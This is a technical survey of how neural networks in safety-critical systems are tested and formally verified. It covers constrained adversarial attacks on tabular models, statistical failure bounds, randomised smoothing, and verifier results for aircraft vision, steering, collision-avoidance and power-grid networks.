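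Software engineers often judge a test suite by how much of the program's code it runs. This measure is useless for a basic neural network, which runs the same code on every image. Neuron coverage instead counts the neurons that at least one test activates. The idea is that a neuron no test has activated may be involved in untested behaviour.

Tests can easily reach full coverage without finding the fault. In the one-input network above, the single test x = 1 switches on both units and gives a safe score of 0.7, although the network fails between 0.5 and 0.65. Stricter criteria count combinations of active units, but a large network has far too many combinations to cover.

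Experiments also give reason to doubt neuron coverage as a measure of test quality. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified existing attacks to favour images that increase coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer errors, and their images looked less natural. An engineer can use low coverage as a hint that a test set lacks variety, but high coverage is not evidence of safety.

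### Attacks on tables

An attack on a tabular model has to produce a row that could exist. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give an example from credit scoring, where a customer's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. They turn this feature constraint into a penalty:

max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2, and a valid row has none.

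*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) builds these penalties into an attack called CAA. Its first stage is a version of PGD that subtracts the penalties from the loss, so changes that break a constraint score lower. If a feature must equal a formula of others, such as distance equals speed times time, the attack recomputes that feature after every step. It halves the step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original row and once from a random row nearby.

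If this stage fails, CAA runs a genetic search called MOEVA. The search combines and varies a population of altered rows, and selects those that come closest to producing a wrong answer with a small change and no broken constraints. MOEVA doesn't use gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles.

Running the faster stage first saves time. On one network that detects phishing addresses, the gradient stage alone took about a second and cut accuracy from 93.6 to 10.9 per cent. MOEVA alone took 75 seconds and cut accuracy to 18.2 per cent. CAA, which runs the gradient stage and then MOEVA, took 17 seconds and cut it to 8.9 per cent. An older gradient attack that ignores relations between features left accuracy at 93.6 per cent.

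That older result would make the network look almost perfectly robust, because when an attack produces an impossible row, the researchers treat it as a failed attempt and count the original row as correctly classified. Suppose an attack that ignores constraints fools a model on 90 of 100 rows, but 85 of the altered rows are impossible. The measured accuracy is then 95 per cent. An attack that produces only possible rows might fool the model on only 60, but the measured accuracy would be 40 per cent.

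In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues used CAA to compare more than 200 models. The benchmark covers credit scoring, predicting survival in intensive care, and detecting phishing, malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The models use five neural-network designs, with either ordinary training or adversarial training, which teaches the model the correct answers for attacked inputs. Some models also train on artificial rows. The attacker tries to hide only the critical cases, such as phishing addresses or patients who will die, so the percentages below are accuracies on those cases.

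| Task | Network | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.9 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 58.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| Credit scoring | RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.8 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 |
| Botnets | VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 |

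The two phishing networks have almost the same clean accuracy but very different accuracy under attack, so a developer could not use clean accuracy to choose the more robust one. Accuracy under attacks that ignore constraints is also an unreliable guide. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between it and accuracy under attacks that respect the constraints.

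Accuracy on the critical class can also improve because a model flags more inputs overall, including harmless ones. After adversarial training, STG's accuracy on phishing addresses under attack rose from 58 to 90 per cent. But the benchmark's precision and recall figures imply that the share of legitimate addresses it flagged also rose, from about 9 to 22 per cent. Operators might start to ignore a plant alarm that went off falsely that often.

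Discarding impossible rows from a test makes sense if the deployed system has an input check that rejects them. Without that check, a faulty sensor or data-entry error can send such a row to the model. An engineer should then test impossible rows separately and count the failures.

A model can also pass because the attack was too weak. One botnet detector kept 94 per cent accuracy under the standard attack, which runs the genetic search for 100 rounds. With 1,000 rounds, its accuracy fell to zero. All the malware detectors kept at least 92 per cent accuracy, but the limits of the search may partly explain this result, because malware rows have 24,222 features and are hard to attack.

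Attacking a tree ensemble directly can also miss many of its failures. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked a random forest for credit scoring and reduced its accuracy from 64.6 to 27.5 per cent. Rows they had designed to fool a neural network reduced it to 6.5 per cent. For an ensemble small enough to verify, an exact solver could find the true worst-case accuracy.

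### How often could a model fail after a clean test?

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the conditions in which the model will work, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

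p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n. A clean test with 2,995 draws supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, while supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million draws. If one draw fails, the tester needs about 4,740 draws in total to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even if the Airbus taxiing classifier had classified all 1,342 test images correctly, the test would have supported only a failure rate below about 1 in 450.

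The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5 per cent of such tests would come out clean. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a tree ensemble and a program that nobody can inspect. The same statistics appear in arguments about how far a whole vehicle has to drive before its makers can call it safe.

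The bound holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. Suppose 1 per cent of the test images show dusk, but the aircraft will taxi at dusk 20 per cent of the time. A clean test of 2,995 images then includes about 30 dusk images, which support only a dusk failure rate below 9.5 per cent. Dusk failures could therefore affect up to 1.9 per cent of images in use, 19 times the 0.1 per cent limit that the test appears to support.

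Testing on video frames often gives false confidence because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 2,995 frames last about 100 seconds. If they come from ten clips, and the model is either right or wrong throughout each clip, the test has only ten independent results. Ten clean results support, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 26 per cent.

Any change to the model after the test also removes the guarantee, even a small retraining run to fix another problem. Repeated testing causes a less obvious error when developers test many versions and release one that passes. If they test 20 versions on fresh draws and every version fails on 1 input in 1,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

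In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address both dependence between samples and changed conditions. They sample complete runs of a closed-loop system, such as a vehicle that steers by camera, so that consecutive frames are not treated as independent samples. From these runs they estimate how often the vision network misjudges the vehicle's position, giving each probability as an interval. A program then computes the lowest probability of a safe run that the intervals allow.

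For a new environment, the team collects more runs and calculates how likely the new error probabilities are to fall inside the old intervals. Suppose the original runs show that the network judges a position correctly between 90 and 95 per cent of the time. If new runs suggest about 92 per cent, the safety result probably still applies, but at 80 per cent it probably doesn't. The team tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and reports that the method reliably detected changed environments.

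### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also give a guarantee about every input near a particular image. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the most common class has a probability p above one half, the vote gives the same class for every image within a distance

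r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of errors, in which a flat boundary separates the images the classifier labels "person" from those it labels "negative". If the image lies a distance r inside the "person" side, noise leaves it on that side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this probability equal to p gives r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the image a distance r to the boundary ties the vote. No other arrangement with the same p allows a tie after a shorter move.

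This radius measures the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), whereas ε limits each pixel separately. A change of 0.58 to a single value would use up the whole radius. A brightness change affects all 3,072 values of a small colour image equally, so the same radius allows an offset of only about 0.01 and can cover very little of an operating condition such as dusk.

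Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If the network assigns all n copies the same class, the limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.62 if 1,000 copies all agree and 0.95 if 100,000 do, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by only about half.

A deterministic proof has no sampling error. If the verifier's method is sound and its code is correct, any specification it proves is true, whereas a smoothing guarantee at 99.9 per cent confidence allows up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the calculated radius is too large. Smoothing also guarantees only the result of the vote, so the original classifier may still fail on an image inside the radius. However, smoothing needs no access to the weights, so it works for networks too large or unusual for a verifier.

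The voting continues after the model enters service, whereas after a deterministic proof the original network runs at its original speed. At 30 camera frames per second and 1,000 noisy copies per frame, the network must run 30,000 times every second. Using fewer copies reduces the computation but makes the vote less certain, and the software may have to return no answer when the vote is close. Developers also usually have to train the network on noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy on clean ones.

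### Testing and proving the same model

Attacks and proofs together often leave some inputs undecided. For some images, Wang and colleagues could neither prove that their handwritten-digit network was robust nor find an attack that fooled it. A developer who ran only the attack would not know which images were undecided.

The gap between testing and verification depends on how many variables the input set has. For one image of a person given to the taxiing classifier, with a brightness offset between −0.1 and 0.1, a tester can try 1,001 evenly spaced offsets in 1,001 runs of the network, without seeing its weights. This finds any failing range wider than 0.0002. A verifier needs the weights, a network made of layers it supports, and an extra layer that applies the brightness offset. It may take far longer, but it also covers the offsets between the tested ones. If the offset varies smoothly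 with the weather, failures confined to those untested offsets add little risk.

If each of the 1,024 pixels can vary independently, a grid would contain too many inputs to test. The tester has to rely on an attack, which may miss the failures. A proof is therefore most valuable in this case, but it is also hardest to obtain because the verifier may run out of time.

Neither result for one image applies to the camera's next photograph, so engineers need sampling again to make claims about new images. If they draw 2,995 images independently from the conditions of use and the verifier proves the specification around every one, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the specification fails for fewer than 1 in 1,000 new images from the same conditions. This claim depends on the sample because each proof covers only changes around one image. Certified accuracy on a test set is subject to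 the same sampling error and, like ordinary accuracy, doesn't measure performance on dusk images if the test set has none.

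## What has been found in camera-based systems?

### A classifier for taxiing aircraft

Elboher and colleagues used the Marabou verifier to check a prototype of Airbus's image classifier for autonomous taxiing. Airbus does not plan to use this version in a product. The classifier's images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. Each image is a square of 224 by 224 pixels, centred on a known object and shrunk to 32 by 32. A proof about the classifier therefore does not cover the earlier task of finding the object in the full frame.

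The team tried five noise radii from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness limits from 0 to 0.5, alone and together, which gives 30 combinations per image. They also tried nine contrast limits from 0.1 to 0.9. A larger limit only adds images to the input set, so a proof for one limit also covers every smaller limit, and a counterexample for one limit also applies to every larger one. Proving each combination separately would therefore waste time.

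The search starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the program marks every larger brightness limit at that noise level as failed and moves to the next lower noise level. If Marabou finds a proof, the program marks all lower noise levels at that brightness limit as proved and moves to the next higher brightness limit. Following the border between proved and failed combinations in this way saved 59 per cent of the noise and brightness queries, leaving about 12 per image. For contrast changes, where only one limit varies, a binary search saved 62 per cent.

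The noise and brightness results cover 1,097 of the 1,145 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The other 48 exceeded the time limit of 80 hours per image.

| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
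| Noise up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Marabou settled nearly every query across all 1,145 images. It proved 1,103 of them robust at a limit of 0.1, 839 at 0.5 and 241 at 0.9.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict, while engineers can reduce some of the noise from a camera. But the comparison is uneven, because a brightness query has one unknown and a noise query has 1,024. Marabou looks for the worst noise pattern, whereas sensor noise is random and would rarely match it. The 325 counterexamples prove that harmful patterns exist, but they don't show how often a camera would produce one. Testing the same images with random noise would help to estimate that.

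Noise was also the hardest change to verify. A successful proof took 84 seconds on average for brightness changes up to 0.5 and 1,887 seconds for noise up to 0.1. At a radius of 0.05, almost half the images were undecided, so the true share of robust images is between 21 and 70 per cent.

The contrast proofs do not cover haze, because haze moves pixels towards a much lighter colour than the dark grey in the contrast formula. The queries also treat every change of class as a failure, so the totals mix harmless errors, such as classifying a vehicle as an aircraft, with the dangerous error of classifying a person as "negative".

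### Boeing's obstacle classifier and landing network

Boeing's obstacle classifier takes much larger images, with 255 by 255 pixels in three colours (195,075 values), and has about 100,000 ReLU units. It was trained to recognize vehicles and people, and it reports a novel object if neither score reaches its threshold. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) checked it with Venus, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. The paper used 20 randomly chosen images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with a limit of two hours per query.

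At a perturbation radius of 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 images robust, taking about 42 minutes per image. At 0.001, it proved six, found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, it proved none, found counterexamples for ten and ran out of time on the other ten.

These radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A radius of 0.001 is too small for any pixel to reach another grey level, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the input set. The proofs are still correct, and they showed that Venus could handle a network of this size, but they give an engineer almost no information about how the network behaves at dusk or with a noisy camera.

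The same study includes a network that decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because of a vehicle on the ground. It takes eight numbers (the position, heading and speed of both) and has 256 ReLU units. Venus resolved every query in under a second. In 50 situations that had led to a collision, the network's warning held for 48 at the smallest radius and 45 at the largest.

Boeing's landing network has a harder task. It locates 16 key points, such as the runway's corners and painted markings, in a greyscale runway image shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. It produces a heatmap for each point, and software takes the brightest pixel as the point's position. A geometric calculation then compares these positions with the runway's known layout to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The network has 75 layers, two million trained parameters and 1.6 million nonlinear units.

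Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, extended Venus to handle this design. Their specification requires all 16 key points to stay on exactly the same pixels. They again used 20 images, with three hours per query.

| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
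| Brightness up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Noise could start to matter anywhere between the last two radii, which differ by a factor of 100,000. Restricting the noise to small areas around the key points made proofs much easier. At a radius of 0.01, Venus verified every image for areas of size 2 and none for areas of size 64.

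Results were again better for brightness and contrast, which each have only one unknown, than for noise. But the specification is stricter than a landing needs, because it counts a one-pixel shift in a single key point as a failure, although the change in the estimated position may be harmless. Like local robustness in general, it also does not check whether the original answer was right.

Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether 20 images represent real landing approaches. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a project that publishes runway images, reports that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on company data or a single simulator and seldom describe their operational design domain in detail.

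### Allowing a tolerable error

A more useful specification would let the key points move as long as the aircraft's estimated position stays accurate enough. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses such a specification for a network that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft. Its loosest requirement allows errors of 10 degrees in each rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. The paper converts these tolerances into joint limits on all the points, because an error in one point may matter only if others move with it.

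Each input set contains every weighted average of a photograph and up to four copies of it, each with a person, vehicle or other object pasted in. Four copies add only four unknowns, but the pasted objects are partly transparent in most of the averages, so a counterexample may show a partly transparent truck.

With one pasted object that did not overlap the aircraft, the verifier verified 199 of 200 images at the loosest requirement. When the permitted errors were cut to a tenth, it verified 10 of 97. Tests of 100 random averages per image found no failure in 86 of those 97, so the low figure may come mostly from the verifier's loose bounds. An earlier method that limited each point separately verified 95 of 200 images at the loosest requirement and none when the permitted errors were halved. The choice of output condition can therefore affect the result as much as the network does.

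Verification was harder when objects covered part of the aircraft. With four objects, the verifier could prove the loosest requirement for only 65 of 126 images, although random testing found no failures. The conversion from position errors to point limits is approximate, so the proofs apply strictly only to the points, not to the aircraft's position.

### Small movements of the camera

A camera mount can shift or twist slightly in service. If the scene is flat, such as a traffic sign or a runway, a homography gives the exact image from the new viewpoint. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) enclose each pixel's value between piecewise linear bounds, much as other researchers do for rotations, and pass the result to the verifier Venus.

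Researchers used the verifier Venus to check a network that detects whether the runway is visible to a pilot. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Venus proved only 16 per cent of test images robust to a camera shift of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent robust to a turn of one degree. These figures are lower limits, because Venus may have been unable to decide some of the remaining images. Even so, an engineer could not use them to support a realistic tolerance for the camera mount.

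Results for traffic signs were worse. Venus proved none of the cases across 100 images and six kinds of motion, including turns of up to five degrees and shifts of up to one metre, and 178 queries ran out of time. On handwritten digits, it proved between 5 and 73 per cent of cases under the same motions. When a camera turns, areas beyond the edge of the original photograph come into view, and the team filled these with black. Filling them with a reflection of the image instead did not change the traffic-sign result, so the padding does not seem to explain the difference.

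Kaulen and colleagues describe the networks in this benchmark as binarized, meaning that their weights or unit outputs can only be −1 or +1. Developers use such networks to save memory and computation. Durand and colleagues note that earlier work had already found these networks fragile under simple pixel changes. The zero is therefore weak evidence about ordinary traffic-sign classifiers.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

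A steering network returns an angle, so a verifier can bound how far a change in the image moves that angle. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports such checks with α,β-CROWN for brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original and for vertical motion blur, each taking less than a second. The NvidiaNet network failed one specification under both changes, and ResNet18 did better.

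Whether the car stays in its lane depends on how the steering error changes over time. Ghalan and colleagues tried to connect steering error to lane keeping in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained two small networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road with tighter corners. In each pair, one network learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units and control only the steering. A conventional controller holds the car at 20 miles per hour.

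At regular positions along each road, the team rendered one image in clear conditions and one in, say, fog, with the camera in exactly the same place. They then defined

x(s) = clear + s(condition − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full condition at s = 1. A real drive could not supply such pairs of images, because no car can return to exactly the same positions in different weather with everything else unchanged. The only unknown at each position is s, so the verifier can split the range of s into 16 slices and bound each slice with CROWN.

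#### From a steering error to a lane departure

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side of a centred car. A constant steering error Δδ turns the car steadily away from the lane, so after T seconds the car has moved sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed (8.94 m/s) and L the distance between the axles (3.005 m). The team set T to 1.85 seconds, which they call the reaction horizon. It stands for how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Setting y to 0.668 metres then gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees.

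At each position, the verifier bounds the difference between the steering on the blended image and the steering on the clear one. It averages these differences over the whole lap (133 positions on the arterial road). The strength s can differ at each position, and the specification holds if no choice of strengths pushes the average beyond the limit in either direction.

Each position has its own strength, so the highest possible average is the average of the highest values at each position. As with a single brightness offset, a tester could therefore estimate the same maximum closely by running the network on 1,000 strengths at each of the 133 positions, or 133,000 images in all. Ghalan and colleagues point out that trying ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ drives, but that figure overstates verification's advantage over testing.

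The average can also be within the limit when the steering error is dangerous. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the limit at two neighbouring positions, which are 1.6 seconds apart, and unaffected everywhere else. By the formula above, the car would leave its lane, but the average over 133 positions would be only 10/133, or 0.075, of the limit. Errors to the left on one bend and to the right on another also cancel in the average. A proof of the averaged specification therefore doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, even in the simulator. The team adopted the average because networks that drove well had failed a limit on the worst single image.

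#### What the laps and the proofs showed

The team drove three laps for each network in each condition at full strength. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre (the limit is 67 centimetres), followed by the verifier's result. Clear conditions have no result to compare, because the difference from the clear image is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
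|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 28 cm | 40 cm, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 12 cm | 11 cm, proved | 26 cm, proved | 16 cm, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | 42 cm | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 40 cm | 59 cm, not proved | 30 cm, not proved | 67 cm, proved |

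All six highway results match the driving, but this agreement is not an independent test, because the team had set the reaction horizon from the steering errors at which highway laps began to fail and had chosen the averaged criterion on the same road. The horizon did not need fine tuning, though. Any value within a range spanning a factor of 1.7 gives the same six results, and that range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time to a surprise.

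The match is weaker on the arterial road, which is the independent test. The network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier could not prove either case. Ghalan and colleagues explain that no single strength pushes the average beyond the limit, but a sequence of different strengths does, reaching 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Some variation is realistic because real fog is patchy, but in these sequences the strength at each position, about 14 metres apart, is chosen to push the steering in the same direction every time. The refusals are correct for the declared input set, which includes many more conditions than any of the laps.

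They also depend on the horizon. With a horizon of 1.5 seconds, the limit would be about 52 per cent higher and both sequences would fall within it. The highway results would stay the same.

#### Failures between clear and full fog

The arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a test at full strength alone would have passed it in both conditions. At lower strengths, the error peaked above the limit, at 1.01 in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun (s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues attribute the network's lane departures in both conditions to these peaks.

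The laps don't support that explanation. The car drove only at full strength, so the network never received the intermediate images, and it left the lane in conditions where it should have stayed in according to the criterion. The final verdict, "not proved", is consistent with the driving, but the reason for that verdict did not occur on the road. The highway network trained on clear images has the same problem in low sun. It left its lane at full strength, although no single strength took its average beyond the limit.

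Two features of the criterion are more likely explanations, and neither requires a hidden failure at intermediate strength. First, the lap average may hide a large error on one bend. Second, the limit assumes that the car starts in the centre of the lane, but this network was already up to 42 centimetres off centre in clear conditions. That leaves 25 of the 67 centimetres, or 0.37 of the margin. If the errors add up, the error in fog, at 0.69 of the margin, would be well over what remains, and the error in low sun, at 0.37, would be right at the limit.

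Such failures may still exist, but the evidence for the failure in fog is weak. The fog peak of 1.01 would drop below the limit if the horizon were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. The low-sun peak of 1.87 is more convincing evidence about blended images.

A blended image differs from a mild version of the condition, however. Suppose dense fog lets through 50 per cent of the light from an object 20 metres away and 6 per cent from one 80 metres away. Fog of half that density would let through 71 and 25 per cent. A half-strength blend gives 75 and 53 per cent, so distant lane markings remain far too clear. The night images include the car's headlights, so a half-strength blend looks like a double exposure of daylight and headlights. In the low-sun images, the whole road lies in the terrain's shadow. A real shadow moves across the road as the sun sinks, but the blend darkens the whole road at once.

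The team could test the claim by rendering fog at several densities, comparing the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends, and driving laps at each density. They call their findings preliminary and propose more driving tests at the intermediate strengths.

The arterial results also come from networks that were hard to reproduce. The team trained 16 more networks on all four conditions and tested them over 83 laps, under a stricter limit than in the main study. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. A proof about one successful network therefore gives no assurance about another network from the same training process.

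### Runway boxes and medical images

Many camera systems first draw a box around an object and pass only that part of the image to the next stage. If the box cuts off part of a runway, the landing calculation may fail, because it is unreliable with fewer than three visible runway corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore counts a detection as robust only if the predicted box contains the whole runway and overlaps the true box closely enough. The overlap condition excludes a box drawn around the entire image. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a margin for enlarging the boxes so that they contain the runway at a chosen rate. This guarantee is statistical and holds only for images like those examples.

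*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also takes a statistical approach. It applies natural corruptions to MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical images, and estimates how likely a random corruption is to change a model's answer. It argues that worst-case robustness is a less practical measure when the disturbances are realistic. This is reasonable for ordinary image noise, and measuring probability avoids the difficulty with the Airbus noise results, where a single rare pattern counts as a failure. But like any estimate from samples, the result may no longer hold once a hospital buys a new scanner.

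## What has been found in models fed with sensor readings and records?

Most of the image studies tested whether a model's output stays the same under small changes to one recorded picture. A collision-avoidance network, by contrast, takes five named inputs with units, so an engineer can state what it should do throughout a region of flight conditions. Splitting such a region finely is also practical for a verifier, because dividing each of the five ranges into eight gives only 32,768 boxes.

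### Collision avoidance

The experimental version of ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Which network it uses depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The inputs to each network are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

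Researchers have used the same ten properties since 2017. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 17 kilometres away. Property 2 applies under the same conditions and requires that this score never be the highest of the five.

Ladner and colleagues report 186 queries from the 2026 competition. These test four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. They do not label each result with its property, but the results appear to follow the usual order of properties and networks. If so, all 45 networks meet property 1 and 39 violate property 2.

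The two results are compatible. A network that scores "clear of conflict" at 1,400 and every turn at 1,200 meets property 1 but still advises a turn. A network that violates property 2 does this somewhere in the region, so it breaks the rule "if the intruder is far away, do not advise a turn". The likely harm is an unnecessary turn, not a collision. The region is also unusual, because one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, slightly faster than sound travels at sea level. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

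Property 3 covers a more dangerous case, in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards one's own aircraft. Both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they will pass or collide in less than a second. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". On the same reading of the results, 42 networks meet this property and three violate it.

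Those three networks handle encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have the longest time left before they lose vertical separation. The aircraft will therefore pass each other at different heights, so "clear of conflict" may be the right advice. The original 2017 study did not apply property 3 to these networks. An engineer who saw only the three counterexamples could easily mistake a badly chosen specification for a dangerous fault.

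Solving times have fallen sharply. The original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for most queries and 25.4 seconds for the slowest. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use. Developers have also had years to tune their tools to these networks, and Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

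Even networks this small usually need branch and bound. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. It seems not to have proved property 1 for any of the networks, probably because the region includes every direction and heading of the intruder.

A new benchmark tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and all 50 of its queries have counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their results. Until its proposers explain which scores should rise or fall with which inputs, the violations could mean that the networks behave erratically or that the rule is too strict.

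### The remaining life of aircraft parts

Airlines service many parts at fixed intervals. A network that estimates a part's remaining useful life from sensor data would let them service a bearing, pump or engine when it needs attention, and could also inform pilots during a flight. The dangerous error is overestimating the remaining life. The competition includes three such networks from Collins Aerospace, trained on data about mechanical parts that wear out during flight.

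The input is a window of recent readings from several sensors. For example, 20 sensors read at 20 successive moments give 400 values, arranged in a grid much like a small image. The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the grid, so they can detect a pattern, such as a sudden rise in vibration, wherever it occurs in the window. Averages over the whole window would lose such patterns.

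Collins proposes three kinds of property. The first is robustness to errors of up to 40 per cent in as many as 16 readings in a recorded window. Since the model outputs a number rather than a class, the specification must limit how far the estimate may move. The right tolerance depends on how airlines use the estimate, because an error of ten hours matters more for a part with 20 hours left than for one with 2,000.

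Monotonicity checks also start from a recorded window and shift its readings by 5 to 20 per cent in one direction. If the network predicts 100 hours of remaining life for that window, and more vibration should never lengthen the prediction, the verifier can search the permitted shifts for a prediction above 100. Because the original prediction is already known, the verifier has to analyse only one copy of the network instead of two.

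This simplification weakens the guarantee. The network would pass if it predicted 60 hours at 10 per cent more vibration and 90 hours at 20 per cent more, even though its prediction rises as the vibration gets worse.

The "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For example, a property might require the predicted life to be under 50 hours if all vibration readings are high. Like the ACAS Xu properties, these properties can cover situations that nobody has recorded. But if every reading can vary independently, a counterexample may be a window in which the vibration jumps from one end of its range to the other at each step, so an engineer has to check whether the counterexample is plausible.

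Seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The results do not separate the three kinds of property, so the counterexamples are hard to interpret. A different estimate is understandable if 16 readings are each wrong by 40 per cent, because several sensors may have failed. A longer predicted life after a 5 per cent rise in vibration would be much harder to justify.

Of two other tools, CORA found all 45 proofs but none of the counterexamples. SobolBox, which starts from sample points spread evenly over the input set, found all 17 counterexamples but only one proof. Testing could therefore have uncovered every known violation in these networks.

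### Power grids and controllers

Grid operators solve an optimization problem to find generator settings that meet demand at low cost without overloading the equipment. A network can predict the solution faster, but nothing in its training guarantees that the prediction obeys physical laws. A benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory checks four rules:

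- The power entering and leaving each point of the grid must balance.
- The flow on each line must stay within its limits.
- Each generator's output must stay within its limits.
- Each voltage must stay within its limits.

Anyone can calculate whether a predicted solution breaks these rules, so the specification does not need a correct answer for comparison. The benchmark adds a second part to the network that calculates the violations, and requires the largest to stay within a tolerance. This part uses squares, sines and cosines, so a verifier that handles only ReLU networks cannot process it.

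The best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 62 of the 69 queries, found counterexamples for six and left one undecided. PyRAT settled 40. The proposers adjusted the load changes and tolerances until a simple gradient attack no longer found violations easily, so these results do not mean that the network obeys the rules about 90 per cent of the time. The six counterexamples are more informative because the simple attack missed these failures, although some may involve loads that cannot occur.

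Another benchmark covers every state that a controlled machine can be in, within fixed limits. Each of its nine control tasks has two to six state variables, such as position and speed. A separate network, called a safety certificate, marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the controller always takes the machine from one marked state to another. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, provided that it moves as the engineers' equations predict.

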